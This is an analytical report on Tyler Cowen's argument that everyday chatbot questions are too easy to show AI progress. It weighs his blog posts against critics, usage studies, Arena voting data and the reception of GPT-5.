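# Tyler Cowen's Claim That Most Users' Questions Are Too Easy to Reveal AI Progress

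## What Cowen claimed, and when

In a series of blog posts in 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that AI models were improving fast but that most users would hardly notice, because their questions were too easy. In his view, the best models already answered questions about recipes, travel plans and standard points of law about as well as anyone could, so a more capable model had little room to do better. The gains continued in fields like mathematics and biology, which few users asked about.

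Cowen teaches at George Mason University and writes the economics blog Marginal Revolution with a colleague, Alex Tabarrok. He is not a computer scientist, but he has long been interested in AI. In an interview he excerpted on the blog in March 2026, he traced that interest to a chess computer he saw at a New Jersey tournament around 1975, and he mentioned his 2013 book on the future of AI, *Average Is Over*, and his regular visits to the major labs. Fortune (2026) reported a keynote in which he told an AI conference that AI would change most jobs without causing mass unemployment. He uses AI heavily and is enthusiastic about it, and much of his evidence about the models comes from questioning them himself.

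The systems in question are large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and answer questions or carry out tasks in words or code. A reasoning model is an LLM that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), who analysed usage records from the AI platform OpenRouter, call o1 the first widely adopted reasoning model. OpenAI also sold a more expensive version, o1 pro, and followed o1 with o3. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. They tend to pick hard ones, since a test that every model passes cannot be used to rank them.

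Cowen makes three claims, each of which could be true or false independently of the others. He claims that AI's answers to everyday questions are close to the best those questions allow, that users therefore misjudge how fast AI is progressing, and that additional intelligence brings diminishing returns even on very hard problems. The phrase "too easy" is a paraphrase that does not appear in the posts below, where Cowen writes of "relatively easy problems" and "near-perfect answers".

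### From "GPT 5.5" to o3

The claim about diminishing returns came first, in a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel that Cowen announced in January 2024 in *My new podcast with Dwarkesh Patel*. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's best model, and Patel asked what a GPT-6 or GPT-7 would be like. Cowen said he did not know how much smarter such a model could get, and that the real advantages might come from fitting AI into people's workflows. He doubted that, past about "GPT 5.5", one could "just turn up the dial on smarts" and have the model unite general relativity with quantum mechanics. He said some problems may have no answer because the universe may not be "that legible".

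Cowen called this a Hayekian point, after Friedrich Hayek, the economist who held that no single mind can gather the knowledge dispersed through a society. Patel countered that billions of copies of a model, talking to one another, might form the kind of decentralised order Hayek described. Cowen agreed that they would be highly productive, but expected them to run into the bottlenecks of human behaviour, law and regulation.

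Listeners disagreed about what the remark meant. Joy, a contributor to the blog Economist Writing Every Day, took it to mean that the universe may be incomprehensible to our kind of intelligence. Joy also quotes a harsher reading from the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, that Cowen was denying that intelligence can go much beyond a smart human's except in speed. A YouTube commenter quoted in the same post objected that nature obeys both theories at once, so a unified answer must exist and physicists just lack data. This objection weakens Cowen's stated reason more than his conclusion, since a smarter model without the data couldn't solve the problem by thought alone either. On any reading, the remark concerns the hardest problems and gives no reason to think that answers about recipes have peaked. OpenAI's version numbers have since passed 5.5, and scores on very hard mathematics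 kept rising after that version.

Cowen's claim about everyday answers grew out of his own use of reasoning models and became stronger over about ten months. In OpenAI's *Tyler Cowen* (2024), an endorsement dated September 12, he said that as far as he could tell, o1 had a good answer to any economics question. Good answers could still be improved, as a dispute that December showed. The economist Scott Sumner had written a long rebuttal of an o1 essay on why inflation is so hard to predict, and Cowen defended the model on Marginal Revolution (2024). He wrote that Sumner was mainly grading o1 on whether prediction had become harder over time, when the question was why it is hard now, and that o1 was closer to the research consensus than Sumner was.

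In that dispute, Cowen judged the essay by how well it reflected what economists believe. Sumner thought the consensus was mistaken, so the two could not have agreed on what a perfect answer would look like. Cowen added that o1 pro gave an even better answer, so o1's answer was not perfect even by his standard.

By February 2025, Cowen was writing about the stronger model. In the Marginal Revolution post *o1 pro*, he reported that he could barely come up with an economics question it failed to answer, and then only by getting "very artificial". He wrote that it would beat him and all his readers in an economics test, but allowed that a small number of people in the world could give him better answers.

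In the same post, Cowen gave a different explanation, that people underrated AI because they had not tried the best model. That was o1 pro, which cost $200 a month, and he advised discounting "rather severely" the complaints of anyone unfamiliar with it. This fits awkwardly with his later argument, because if o1 pro gave noticeably better answers, the answers most people were getting in early 2025 still had room to improve. The two claims are compatible if o1 pro was better on an economist's questions but not on a cook's, though Cowen does not make that distinction in the post.

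A month later, Mind Matters' *Why LLMs Are Not Boosting Productivity* (2025) objected that if LLMs were as reliably useful as Cowen claimed, businesses would already be profiting from them. Cowen had already given a partial answer on February 3 in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), where he argued that large, inefficient parts of the economy would be slow to adopt AI however good it was.

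On April 16, 2025, OpenAI released o3, and Cowen declared that it was artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term usually means an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, but definitions vary, and Cowen declined to choose one. In his Marginal Revolution post *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?*, he dismissed benchmarks and proposed a test that anyone can run: ask o3 many questions, then ask yourself "just how much smarter was I expecting AGI to be?"

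This is a weak test of AGI, for a reason found in Cowen's later posts. Most questions that come to mind are ones a very good model already answers well, so they cannot distinguish it from a much better model. The test does show how a user's impressions can max out, a point Cowen took up that summer.

### The posts of July and September 2025

In early July, in *A consumption basket approach to measuring AI progress* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), Cowen proposed measuring AI progress the way statistical offices track the cost of living. These offices price a basket of the goods that households buy, weighting each item by its share of spending. Many AI evaluations use hard problems, such as those of the International Math Olympiad, a contest for gifted school students. Cowen wrote that real users mostly bring "relatively easy problems," such as standard legal advice, homework, travel plans, changes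 to a recipe, or a need for someone to talk to. He proposed weighting each use by the time people spend on it or, better, by what they would pay for it.

He did not calculate such an index, but he wrote that he "strongly" suspected it would show staggering progress since late 2022 and much less future progress than people expected. Past progress would look much larger than on many of the usual tests because everyday answers had become so much better and more reliable. Future progress would be limited because many answers "just can't get that much better". He gave the example of legal advice, which cannot improve much once it is correct, however powerful the model.

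The result depends on the weights. Suppose hypothetically that nine tenths of the basket consists of homework, recipes and similar questions. Once those answers can no longer improve, nine tenths of the index stops rising, regardless of progress in biology. Cowen expected the gap between this index and the Olympiad-style measure to widen, especially if everyday uses stayed much the same, since researchers can always find new problems that the models can't solve.

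Cowen also recognized that the basket of questions might change. Economists who compare living standards across years get different answers depending on whether they use the earlier year's weights or the later year's. A researcher could instead guess how people will use LLMs in five years and track progress on those uses, which Cowen called more speculative. A model might answer the 2025 basket about as well as possible but fall far short of that on the 2030 one, so the claim that answers have peaked holds only for a given set of questions. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz rejected the claim even for the questions people were asking at the time.

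A companion post from the same month, Marginal Revolution's *A household expenditure approach to measuring AI progress* (2025), gives another reason why people might not feel the gains. Cowen went through the main items of a family budget and found little that AI would soon make cheaper. Limited housing supply keeps rents high, new farming methods spread slowly, longer lives mean more spending on medicine, and students will still have to pay for credentials. He wrote that models could be "just tremendous" while living costs stayed the same or rose. This argument would apply even if every answer were improving quickly, so it does not depend on any ceiling.

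Cowen made the argument most fully in September, in Marginal Revolution's *How to think about AI progress*. He drew on Austrian capital theory, which focuses on how long different investments take to produce returns. Easy, short-term projects get done first, and for LLMs these were the wide range of queries that now had "near-perfect answers". He wrote that in ten years the word "strawberry" will still have three r's and models will still give that answer. Chatbots had been well known for miscounting those letters. Answers about the meaning of life will not improve much either, he argued, because the question "is not ideally specified in the first place".

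Cowen called AI's progress on hard projects, such as problems in the biosciences or at the Olympiad, steady and impressive. But he expected it to take years to change daily life, citing clinical trials, drug approval and people's reluctance to take useful vaccines. He therefore predicted that people would complain that AI was failing them, and said "mostly they will be wrong".

In January 2024 Cowen questioned whether more intelligence would solve the deepest problems. His September 2025 post does not repeat that doubt about "GPT 5.5". In it he said that models were advancing on hard problems and that users would be slow to see the results. A reader can accept this later position and still reject the earlier one.

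### The argument step by step

Cowen never set the argument out formally. Put together from the July and September posts, it runs as follows.

1. Most people bring LLMs relatively easy problems. This is close to the wording of Cowen's July post.
2. The best models already answer a wide range of such queries almost perfectly. Cowen's September post states this outright.
3. An almost perfect answer cannot get much better, however capable the model. Both posts contain this step.
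4. Some other questions are too loosely put for a much better answer to exist. This is Cowen's point about the meaning of life.
5. Models keep improving on hard problems, but the results take years to reach daily life. This, too, is Cowen's, from September.
6. People will go on asking much the same things. Cowen raised this in July as a possibility and did not assert it.
7. People judge AI progress mainly by the answers they get themselves. This step is a reconstruction. Cowen blamed "cognitive error and biases" without naming them.
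8. Therefore users will see little change and will wrongly conclude that AI has stalled. Cowen drew this conclusion in September, but the derivation from steps 1 to 7 is a reconstruction.

The argument depends most on step 2, which Cowen supported with examples and his own experience rather than data. Step 7 is easy to overlook. Someone who never asks an LLM anything difficult can still read in the news that one has solved a famous problem, so the conclusion follows only if such reports count for less than personal experience.

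### Lovely's version: who asks the hard questions

The idea that AI progress had become hard to see predates Cowen's claim. In December 2024, he linked to an item under the words "AI progress is massive but increasingly non-legible". On January 8, 2025, TIME published *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, an essay in which the journalist Garrison Lovely made the case at length, in response to a wave of articles that said AI had hit a wall.

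Lovely's evidence came from benchmarks. In June 2023 the best model scored barely above chance on the hardest set of PhD-level science questions, which the test's designers wrote so that a web search would not reveal the answers. In September 2024 o1 became the first model to beat human experts on them, and in December o3 raised the score by about another 10%. On a test of fixing real bugs in open-source software, the top score rose from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. In *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, Lovely also cited a rise from 2% to 25% within months on a very hard mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. These figures are now old, and scores on hard mathematics have kept rising.

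Lovely argued that most people missed such gains because they do not do graduate-level science. He worried that voters and officials who cannot see the improvement for themselves might ignore it, and so fail to prepare for what follows.

Cowen and Lovely agree up to this point, but they differ on what ordinary users see. In Lovely's account, users still met frequent hallucinations (confident false statements) and basic failures of reasoning, which made it easy to dismiss the advances elsewhere. Lovely's example was a chatbot that could not count the letters in "strawberry". On this view, users could still notice if a model became more reliable. Eight months later, Cowen used the same word as his example of a question that models had solved for good. He argues that even a user who pays close attention will notice little change, because answers to easy questions have almost no room left to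 improve.

The economist Arnold Kling's experience fits both accounts. In *Is AI Progress Stalling?*, he wrote that he was doing nothing with AI that he could not have done two years earlier. He had read that the models had become much better at mathematics, but he did not use them for that. His report does not show whether the answers he got had stopped improving or whether he had stopped looking for improvement.

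## How better models can look the same to their users

Kling's report that he was doing nothing new with AI has several possible explanations. The older models may have already answered his questions as well as anyone could. He may have been unable to tell a good answer from a better one, or he may not have been using the better models. Cowen's argument depends on the older answers having already been good.

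### The analogy with capital theory

Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who worked out Austrian capital theory in the 1880s, gave the example of a farmer who lives some way from a spring. The farmer can drink from cupped hands right away, make a bucket first, or spend much longer building a wooden channel to the house. The slower methods eventually bring more water. People who don't like waiting take the quick returns first and turn to the longer projects later.

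Cowen's September Marginal Revolution post compares easy answers to a finished water channel, and part of the analogy works well. The channel delivers water every day, but nobody in the house sees it improve. Cowen likewise expects people to go on benefiting from easy answers, which companies may build into more productive services, while the answers stay the same.

The analogy is weaker where Cowen equates hard projects with long-term ones. A model may need great ability to fix an obscure bug, but the programmer can use the fix the same afternoon. Taking a patient's history requires much less ability, yet a hospital might spend years approving a system that does it. Developers also train general models, which improve at many things at once and unevenly, so they did not finish the easy work before starting on the hard work. Those models were improving quickly at graduate-level science while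 chatbots still miscounted the letters in "strawberry".

Cowen divides work into easy tasks that models already do well and hard problems whose results take a long time to arrive. Programming fits neither group. Its problems are hard but the results arrive quickly, so a programmer can notice a better model the week it comes out.

### Three kinds of question

Some questions, like how many r's are in "strawberry", have a right answer that a smarter model can only repeat, perhaps faster or at lower cost. Mowshowitz rejects Cowen's claim about everyday answers, but concedes something close to this in a 2025 post titled *GPT-5*. He wrote that simple questions often have "correct" answers if you think only about "local myopic goals". He added that intelligence still helps, but less often and in ways that are harder to notice. A model may perfectly reword someone's angry email to a landlord, when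 a shrewder adviser would have told them not to send it.

Other questions are underspecified, and Cowen's example, the meaning of life, may always be. But "what should I cook tonight?" is underspecified only because the model lacks information about the user. A model that has a record of the user's allergies can give a better answer without being any smarter. In August 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the big advance in GPT-6 would be memory, which was meant to retain a user's preferences, habits and tone of voice, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shifts focus to GPT-6 after the rocky rollout*. So Cowen's reason for expecting these answers not to improve applies to fewer questions than it first seems to.

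Smarter models can do much better on hard, concrete problems, such as finding a drug that works, but few users ask a chatbot to solve them. By the time a drug has gone through the years of trials and approvals that Cowen describes, a patient who takes it may have no reason to connect it with a language model.

### An illustration with numbers

A simple model, made for this report and not taken from Cowen, shows how large the effect could be. Let F(a) be the share of a user's questions that an AI of ability a answers as well as the question allows. When a new AI of ability a₂ replaces one of ability a₁, the visible gain is F(a₂) − F(a₁), which can't exceed 1 − F(a₁) however capable the new AI is.

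A user also has to distinguish the gain from luck. Write p₁ for F(a₁) and p₂ for F(a₂). The number of questions the user must put to each AI is then roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from asking for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| The user's questions | Older AI | Newer AI | Visible gain | Questions needed per AI |
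|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost all everyday | 97% | 98.5% | 1.5 points | about 1,530 |
| Nine tenths everyday, one tenth hard | 92% | 96% | 4 points | about 550 |
| All hard | 20% | 60% | 40 points | about 20 |

The middle row assumes that both AIs answer every everyday question fully and that each does as well on the hard ones as it does in the bottom row. At ten questions a day, the everyday user would need about five months with each AI, and the user with only hard questions would need two days. The mixed user can save time by ignoring the everyday questions and comparing answers to the hard ones, twenty of which come up in about 200 questions.

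Even in the top row, the newer AI fails half as often, which matters to anyone who has to rely on every answer. The calculation overstates how easily users would notice the difference, since it assumes that they recognise and count every failure.

The model treats each answer as either full or not, which Cowen's own experience suggests is too crude. His praise for o1 pro in February 2025 would put his F for economics close to 1. Yet in August, in Marginal Revolution's *GPT-5, a short and enthusiastic review*, he found GPT-5 much better than o3 on his topics and praised its writing, speed and ability to anticipate what he might want to ask next. Either his questions had left more room for improvement than he thought, or he valued things that a count of full answers doesn't measure.

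In the model, the user's questions also stay the same. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in July 2026 that after six months people send 50% more messages a day and use ChatGPT for twice as many kinds of work, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Reaches 1 Billion Active Users as AI Becomes Daily Habit*. More varied work isn't necessarily harder, but if it is, F falls for the AI they already have, which leaves more room for them to notice improvement in the next one.

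### What people ask chatbots

In September 2025, OpenAI researchers and academic economists published a study of ChatGPT conversations. They used GPT-5 to sort messages by topic and purpose, and checked its sorting against human judgments. Practical guidance, which includes tutoring and how-to advice, made up 28.3% of messages, writing 28.1% and seeking information 21.3%. Only 4.2% were about computer programming. About 73% of messages had nothing to do with work. According to a summary by the United Nations University, two thirds of the writing requests were for changes to the user's own text, such as edits or translations.

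The same three topics still led in August 2026, when OpenAI published *From asking to doing*. Requests to make or analyse images and other media were growing fastest and had reached 7.8% of messages. OpenAI's figures leave out business accounts and its coding tool Codex, so they probably understate technical use, as the company acknowledges in *Signals individual data* (2026). The mix also varies between groups of users. For example, practical guidance makes up 14.7% of the conversations in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), compared with 28.8% in OpenAI's global figures.

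This seems to fit Cowen's picture of users asking about recipes and homework, but a single topic can include both easy and hard questions. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of 202,590 conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, raises the same problem, noting that outsiders cannot examine what falls within each category in the aggregate reports.

*How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (2026), by Gu, Jeong and colleagues at the data company Scale, analysed 583,043 opening prompts from Scale's contributors, who have free access to all the frontier models. The researchers inferred each person's profession from a résumé and graded the difficulty of prompts. When medical professionals asked about medicine, 61.2% of their prompts were highly difficult, as were 50.7% of lawyers' prompts about law. Non-experts asked easier questions. Within the broad topic of health, they asked about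 exercise, sleep or skin conditions, while clinicians were more likely to ask about surgery or severe psychiatric disorders.

An older estimate comes from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena, then Arena), a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In May 2024, Arena counted about 20% of prompts as hard, meaning they met at least six of seven criteria, such as specificity and the need for specialist knowledge. AI enthusiasts are probably overrepresented among its visitors, so the share of hard prompts among ordinary users may be lower. These figures support Cowen's premise that most people ask fairly easy questions, though the premise looks wrong for doctors and lawyers at work. The figures don't show that the answers are nearly perfect.

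### What blind comparisons reveal

If easy questions hide differences between models, voters should declare more draws on those questions. Tang, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025), using three sets of Arena votes, the largest covering 106,000 contests among 55 models. Between 30% and 40% of contests ended in a draw. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty of 3,000 sampled queries from 0 to 5, and draws were 37% more likely on queries rated 0.

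Even among the pairs of models most unequal in strength, draws were only 4% to 11% less likely than usual. So a voter could compare a weak model with a much stronger one and still quite often see no difference, as Cowen's argument would predict.

However, difficulty had a significant effect on the likelihood of a draw only for the very easiest queries. If about 35% of contests are draws overall, a 37% increase brings the figure to roughly half, so voters still preferred one answer in about half of the easiest contests. They noticed some difference between the answers, though it may have been in tone or layout.

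Tang and colleagues also rated how subjective each query was. Draws were more common on the most objective queries and less common on the most subjective ones, perhaps because creative tasks provoke stronger reactions. This fits poorly with Cowen's claim. A question like the meaning of life may have no best answer, but people still prefer some answers to others. Users could therefore see a new model as better or worse on such questions even if it is just as intelligent as the old one.

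Models are easier to tell apart on hard questions. Arena found in May 2024 that the win rate of Meta's Llama 3 against other top models fell from 50% or more to around 40% as prompts met more of the criteria for hardness. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, also from 2024, presents an automated test built from 500 hard prompts. The test separated models better than the Arena rankings did, even though the rankings drew on more than a million human votes.

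More recent models show the same pattern. In *Studying the Frontier*, LMArena compared models' December 2025 ratings on general prompts with their ratings on the hardest prompts from expert users. xAI's Grok 4.1 led Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 by 5 points on general prompts and trailed it by 105 on expert ones. LMArena's ratings work much like those in chess, where a lead of d points implies an expected score of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)). On that scale, Grok would win about 51% of general contests and Opus about 65% of expert ones.

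LMArena picked that pair because the contrast was striking, and the typical shift across 139 models was smaller. Reasoning models gained a median of 15 points on expert prompts relative to their general rating, while the other models lost a median of 9. That 24-point difference would turn an even contest into one the reasoning model wins roughly 53% of the time.

The expert category also changes both the questions and the people judging the answers. The forecaster Peter Wildeford argued in *GPT-5* (2025) that the judges were the problem. He said current models were too good for a typical user's needs, and typical voters could no more tell a good model from a great one than a $5 wine from a $500 wine. But if voters fail to recognise a better answer, the question still leaves room for improvement. Cowen's and Wildeford's explanations both predict draws, so counting votes cannot distinguish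 between them.

Gu and colleagues offer some evidence that ratings depend on who is judging. In 32,535 contests over coding tasks, software engineers rated Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models more highly than other people did. But the engineers may also have been asking harder coding questions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the judge's skill. A cleaner test would show experts and ordinary users the same pairs of answers to everyday questions.

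### The reception of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many people took it as evidence that AI progress was slowing. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman had told journalists it felt like talking to "a PhD-level expert in any topic". Within days the company faced the largest user backlash in its history, according to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*. Users were angry largely because OpenAI had cut off GPT-4o and other older models without warning. Some had grown attached to GPT-4o, though Altman said very few had intense relationships with it. OpenAI restored access, and Altman admitted the company had "screwed some things up".

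Much of the backlash is poor evidence for Cowen's claim, because people were complaining about losing a model they liked. But the backlash does fit the Arena result on subjective questions, since users who might miss a gain in reasoning immediately noticed a change in the chatbot's manner.

Easy questions are less likely to explain the disappointment among specialists. Wildeford reported that the mathematician Daniel Litt noticed no improvement in mathematical work, and Litt's questions were presumably not too easy. Wildeford attributed the disappointment to GPT-5 being an incremental step, in line with existing trends. He had used those trends to predict that GPT-5 would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person 2 hours 54 minutes. The evaluation group METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes, well within his range of error.

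Mowshowitz argued that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was large, but that o1 and o3 had already delivered much of it. A user who has followed every release sees a series of small steps, even if they add up to a large one. This would make progress hard to notice whether or not answers were already nearly as good as they could be.

Altman gave an explanation much like Cowen's. Futurism quoted him as saying that models had "already saturated the chat use case", and he told CNBC that chatbots would not get much better. Mowshowitz took him to mean ordinary casual chat, since Altman also said that AI models were still improving rapidly. Altman had an interest in giving this explanation after a poor launch. Futurism also quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus, who did not hear many companies say that 2025 models were a lot more useful than 2024 models, despite their higher benchmark scores. Companies use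 models for harder tasks than finding recipes, so if Marcus is right, some of the benchmark gains were not carrying over to work.

### Were users seeing the better models?

Another reason many users might have seen little progress before GPT-5 is that they weren't using reasoning models. Fortune noted that the launch gave free users access to one for the first time. Wildeford estimated that about 98% of ChatGPT's users were on the free tier. After the launch, Altman published figures, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), showing that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%. Among subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan, it had risen from 7% to 24%.

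Before the launch, more than 99% of free users did not use the kind of model that was making most of the news on a typical day. They could not have noticed how good o3 was, however hard their questions were. Lack of access explains their experience at least as well as saturation does.

GPT-5 was several models behind one name. Software called a router selected which one answered, switching to deeper reasoning for questions that seemed to need it (Fortune, 2025). The business professor Ethan Mollick complained that people who asked "GPT-5" sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst. In a post that Willison (2025) quoted, Mollick wrote that GPT-5 ranked first on one index at its highest reasoning setting but below the older GPT-4.1 at its lowest. Users routed to the weaker version could therefore have seen worse answers than they got from an older model.

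This explanation fits Plus subscribers less well. They could already choose o3 from a menu, and on a typical day 93% of them did not. The model names may have confused some of them. Others may have been satisfied with the default because their questions were easy, which is Cowen's explanation. The share using reasoning later rose to 24%, but that doesn't show which explanation is right, because the router was now choosing reasoning for people who had not asked for it. Daily figures also can't show how many people had never tried a reasoning model, because someone who used one only on Sundays would be missing from the count on the other six days.

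Better evidence came in January 2026 from OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang*, which compared Plus users who all had automatic access to reasoning. OpenAI measured how much text its models generated while reasoning, on the grounds that harder questions usually need more of it. A user at the 95th percentile used seven times as much as the median user, and almost three times as much per message. Since these people paid for the same plan, differences in access cannot explain much of the gap. The gap is consistent with the typical subscriber asking easier questions, although heavy users may also choose longer reasoning for questions that don't need it. Most active users at businesses with ChatGPT Enterprise had tried reasoning, but 14% never had.

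OpenAI, which has an interest in heavier use, presents the gap as unused potential. It found that firms in the top tenth for AI use generated 8.3 times as much output per active user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January 2026. People at these firms are increasingly delegating whole tasks to AI, and a better model has more chances to stand out on a whole task than on a single question.

Free users' access got worse again on December 11, 2025, when OpenAI stopped automatically sending their harder questions to a reasoning model and made the cheaper GPT-5.2 Instant the default, as Gizmodo reported in *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. Gizmodo thought the company was betting that people wouldn't notice. If most of their questions were as easy as Cowen thinks, that was a fairly safe bet. But free users who had a hard question and kept the default were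 again judging AI progress by a model that was not OpenAI's best.

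## Whether everyday answers have stopped improving

Most people may ask chatbots fairly easy questions and still get mediocre answers. Cowen's argument depends on the answers being nearly perfect. In his July 2025 post on Marginal Revolution, he wrote that the best models already gave such answers, and that anyone who disagreed would find this true "very soon".

Benchmarks are little help in checking whether everyday answers have stopped improving. According to the University of Sydney's *What are people actually doing with AI?*, they rarely cover everyday tasks such as rewriting an email or summarising an article, because companies publish scores on academic exams and coding puzzles. Much of the argument therefore relies on reports from people who tried the models and disagreed about the results.

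A year after Cowen's post, the machine learning researcher Colin Raffel made a related argument in *When will language models be good enough?* (2026). He asked whether a model needs to be able to settle open mathematical conjectures to write a taco recipe, and he compared language models to aircraft. In the 1960s people expected airliners to keep getting faster, but sixty years later they still resemble the Boeing 747, because supersonic flight costs too much for the time it saves.

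Raffel's "good enough" is a weaker claim than Cowen's "near-perfect." It means that an improvement isn't worth its price, not that hardly any improvement is possible. Faster airliners, for example, are possible, and passengers would enjoy them if the fare were the same. If Raffel is right and Cowen is wrong, users would still notice a better model that they got for free.

### Answers that fit the person asking

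On July 10, 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that even on the queries people were already making, LLM answers were not "anywhere close to optimal" and could use more context and better suit the user's situation. He was probably answering Cowen. He denied that there is "little room for future progress" on practical queries, a claim Cowen had just made, and a reader who quoted the passage in the comments then immediately discussed "TC".

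That reader suspected that Cowen could add "for Tyler Cowen" to any question and get an answer suited to his tastes, which might put him a year or two ahead of everyone else. This would probably work because models have learned from his many years of public writing. If the reader is right, Cowen's own experience, which is most of his evidence, overstates how well the same models serve most other users.

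Cowen's best reply is that a chatbot with more information about its user is not a smarter chatbot. This defends the version of his claim in his September post on Marginal Revolution, where he predicted little visible progress "in the underlying models themselves" but accepted that services built on them will improve. It doesn't defend the July version, which was about the answers, because a user who gets a better answer has no reason to care which part of the product produced it.

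Fitting an answer to a person can also take intelligence. One of Cowen's examples is legal advice. If a tenant asks whether a landlord may keep the deposit, a model's answer can be correct about the rule without helping the tenant decide whether to sue, which depends on the lease and on what the tenant can prove. A good lawyer knows which of these to ask about. A model whose reply included those questions would give better advice than one that gave only the rule, even though both were right about the law.

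Another commenter on the same post, a network engineer, found ChatGPT extremely good at graduate homework but not great at the engineer's actual job. The engineer thought this was because teachers design homework problems to be solvable and people have written a great deal about the popular ones, whereas hardly anyone has documented a strange fault on an unpopular platform. The engineer also noticed more of a model's limits the longer they used it. This is only one person's report, but it conflicts with the idea that people run out of complaints about a chatbot as they get used to it.

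### The dispute with Scott Sumner

In December 2024, Cowen challenged his readers to stump o1 on economics. Sumner tried on Econlib, but he couldn't find o1 and used GPT-4o mini, a small model that one commenter ranked as OpenAI's weakest. He asked it how the amounts of oil consumed and produced change when the price rises and the market stays in equilibrium, a question that could come from an introductory course.

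In equilibrium, oil consumption equals production, so the two have to move together. When the price rises, both increase if the cause is higher demand and decrease if the cause is lower supply. GPT-4o mini reasoned from the price alone and concluded that consumption would fall and production would rise with the market still in equilibrium. Repeated hints from Sumner didn't help.

Readers then put the question to o1, which got it right. One reported that o1 took 16 seconds, while the smaller o1-mini gave a wrong answer within a couple of seconds. So anyone who switched from o1-mini to o1 could have seen the improvement by asking a textbook question.

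All of this is consistent with Cowen's claim, which was about the best models. No later model can do much better than o1 did on the oil question. But about 95% of ChatGPT's users mainly used weaker free models as of April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*. Their everyday answers could therefore keep improving as long as those models lagged behind the best ones.

The weaker models also gave better answers when the question was worded more carefully. When a reader named Vaidas Urba added a warning against reasoning from a price change, GPT-4o gave three perfect answers and one good one in four attempts. The model could do the economics, but it needed a warning that users who have to ask the question probably wouldn't know to give.

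The argument over inflation was harder to settle. In his prompt for the o1 essay, Cowen had also asked why the difficulty of predicting inflation led economists to reject monetarism, the view that the money supply drives prices. Sumner called the result "mostly a mix of empty clichés and irrelevant comments". According to the essay, measures of the money supply were once dependable guides to inflation. Sumner replied that they never were, and guessed that o1 had picked up the mistake from textbooks. He also complained that the essay left out the interest the Federal Reserve pays on bank reserves, which he considered a key point.

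Cowen disagreed on each count in a reply on Marginal Revolution. He said the link between money and incomes had looked stable in Milton Friedman's day and had persuaded many very intelligent economists. He considered interest on reserves a one-time problem for forecasters and thought the research literature was right to play it down. He also thought o1 had done better on the subject than Paul Krugman, a Nobel laureate.

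Both men know the subject well, but one thought the answer was a fair summary of the field and the other thought it read like a student trying to fill the page. Someone without their training could hardly have judged who was right. Sumner noticed this problem in himself, since he was already "highly impressed" by AI outside his own field. He ended his post by defining Gell-Mann amnesia, the habit of spotting a newspaper's errors on a subject you know and then trusting it on everything else.

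If chatbot users have the same habit, they will overrate answers on subjects they know little about, which are presumably the ones they ask about most. A traveller may be delighted with an itinerary that a local would find absurd. Users' reports of near-perfect answers would then be weak evidence that the answers are near-perfect. Users would also fail to notice progress, as Cowen predicted, even if answers still had room to improve, because they wouldn't notice a later model correcting flaws they had missed.

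Gell-Mann amnesia doesn't explain Cowen's own view, since he was judging answers in his own field, economics. But even there, o1 had room to improve. Urba pointed out that Cowen's prompt had essentially dictated the essay's conclusion, and instead asked o1 for the five best arguments on each side of market monetarism, the school Sumner belongs to, followed by a verdict. Sumner, o1's harshest critic, had found the first essay clichéd. He said he could do much better than the new answer himself, but that it beat what many economics students would write. The model was the same, so the improvement came from the fairer prompt.

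### How often the model gets it right

The day after OpenAI released o3, Marcus published *OpenAI’s o3 and Tyler Cowen’s Misguided AGI Fantasy*, an essay attacking Cowen for calling the model AGI. Much of it is about Cowen's conduct, but the part about o3's errors is more relevant to the quality of its answers. Marcus cited a test by Colin Fraser, a consistent sceptic of LLMs, in which o3 got about 87% of sums with fairly large numbers right. He also cited the AI research company Transluce, which had published many examples of o3 making things up.

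No amount of intelligence can improve on the correct answer to a sum, but o3 missed that answer about one time in eight. In his strawberry example, Cowen treats a question as finished once a model has answered it correctly, which leaves out how often the model gets it wrong. That error rate also matters to people who ask thousands of such questions.

Cowen partly conceded the point a day after his AGI post. In a passage quoted in New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025), he wrote that o3 "doesn't get everything right" and that people could trick it, typically with questions that are quite simple for humans. He considered this minor compared with the vast range of topics on which it "wipes the floor with the humans". He could add that nobody needs a chatbot for long addition and that ordinary users don't ask trick questions.

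Some failures that spring involved no trick questions. o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model released alongside o3, told a hangman player who guessed B that the word didn't contain one, though the word was "butterfly". Someone else tried the same prompt and had a normal game, so o4-mini's performance varied between attempts.

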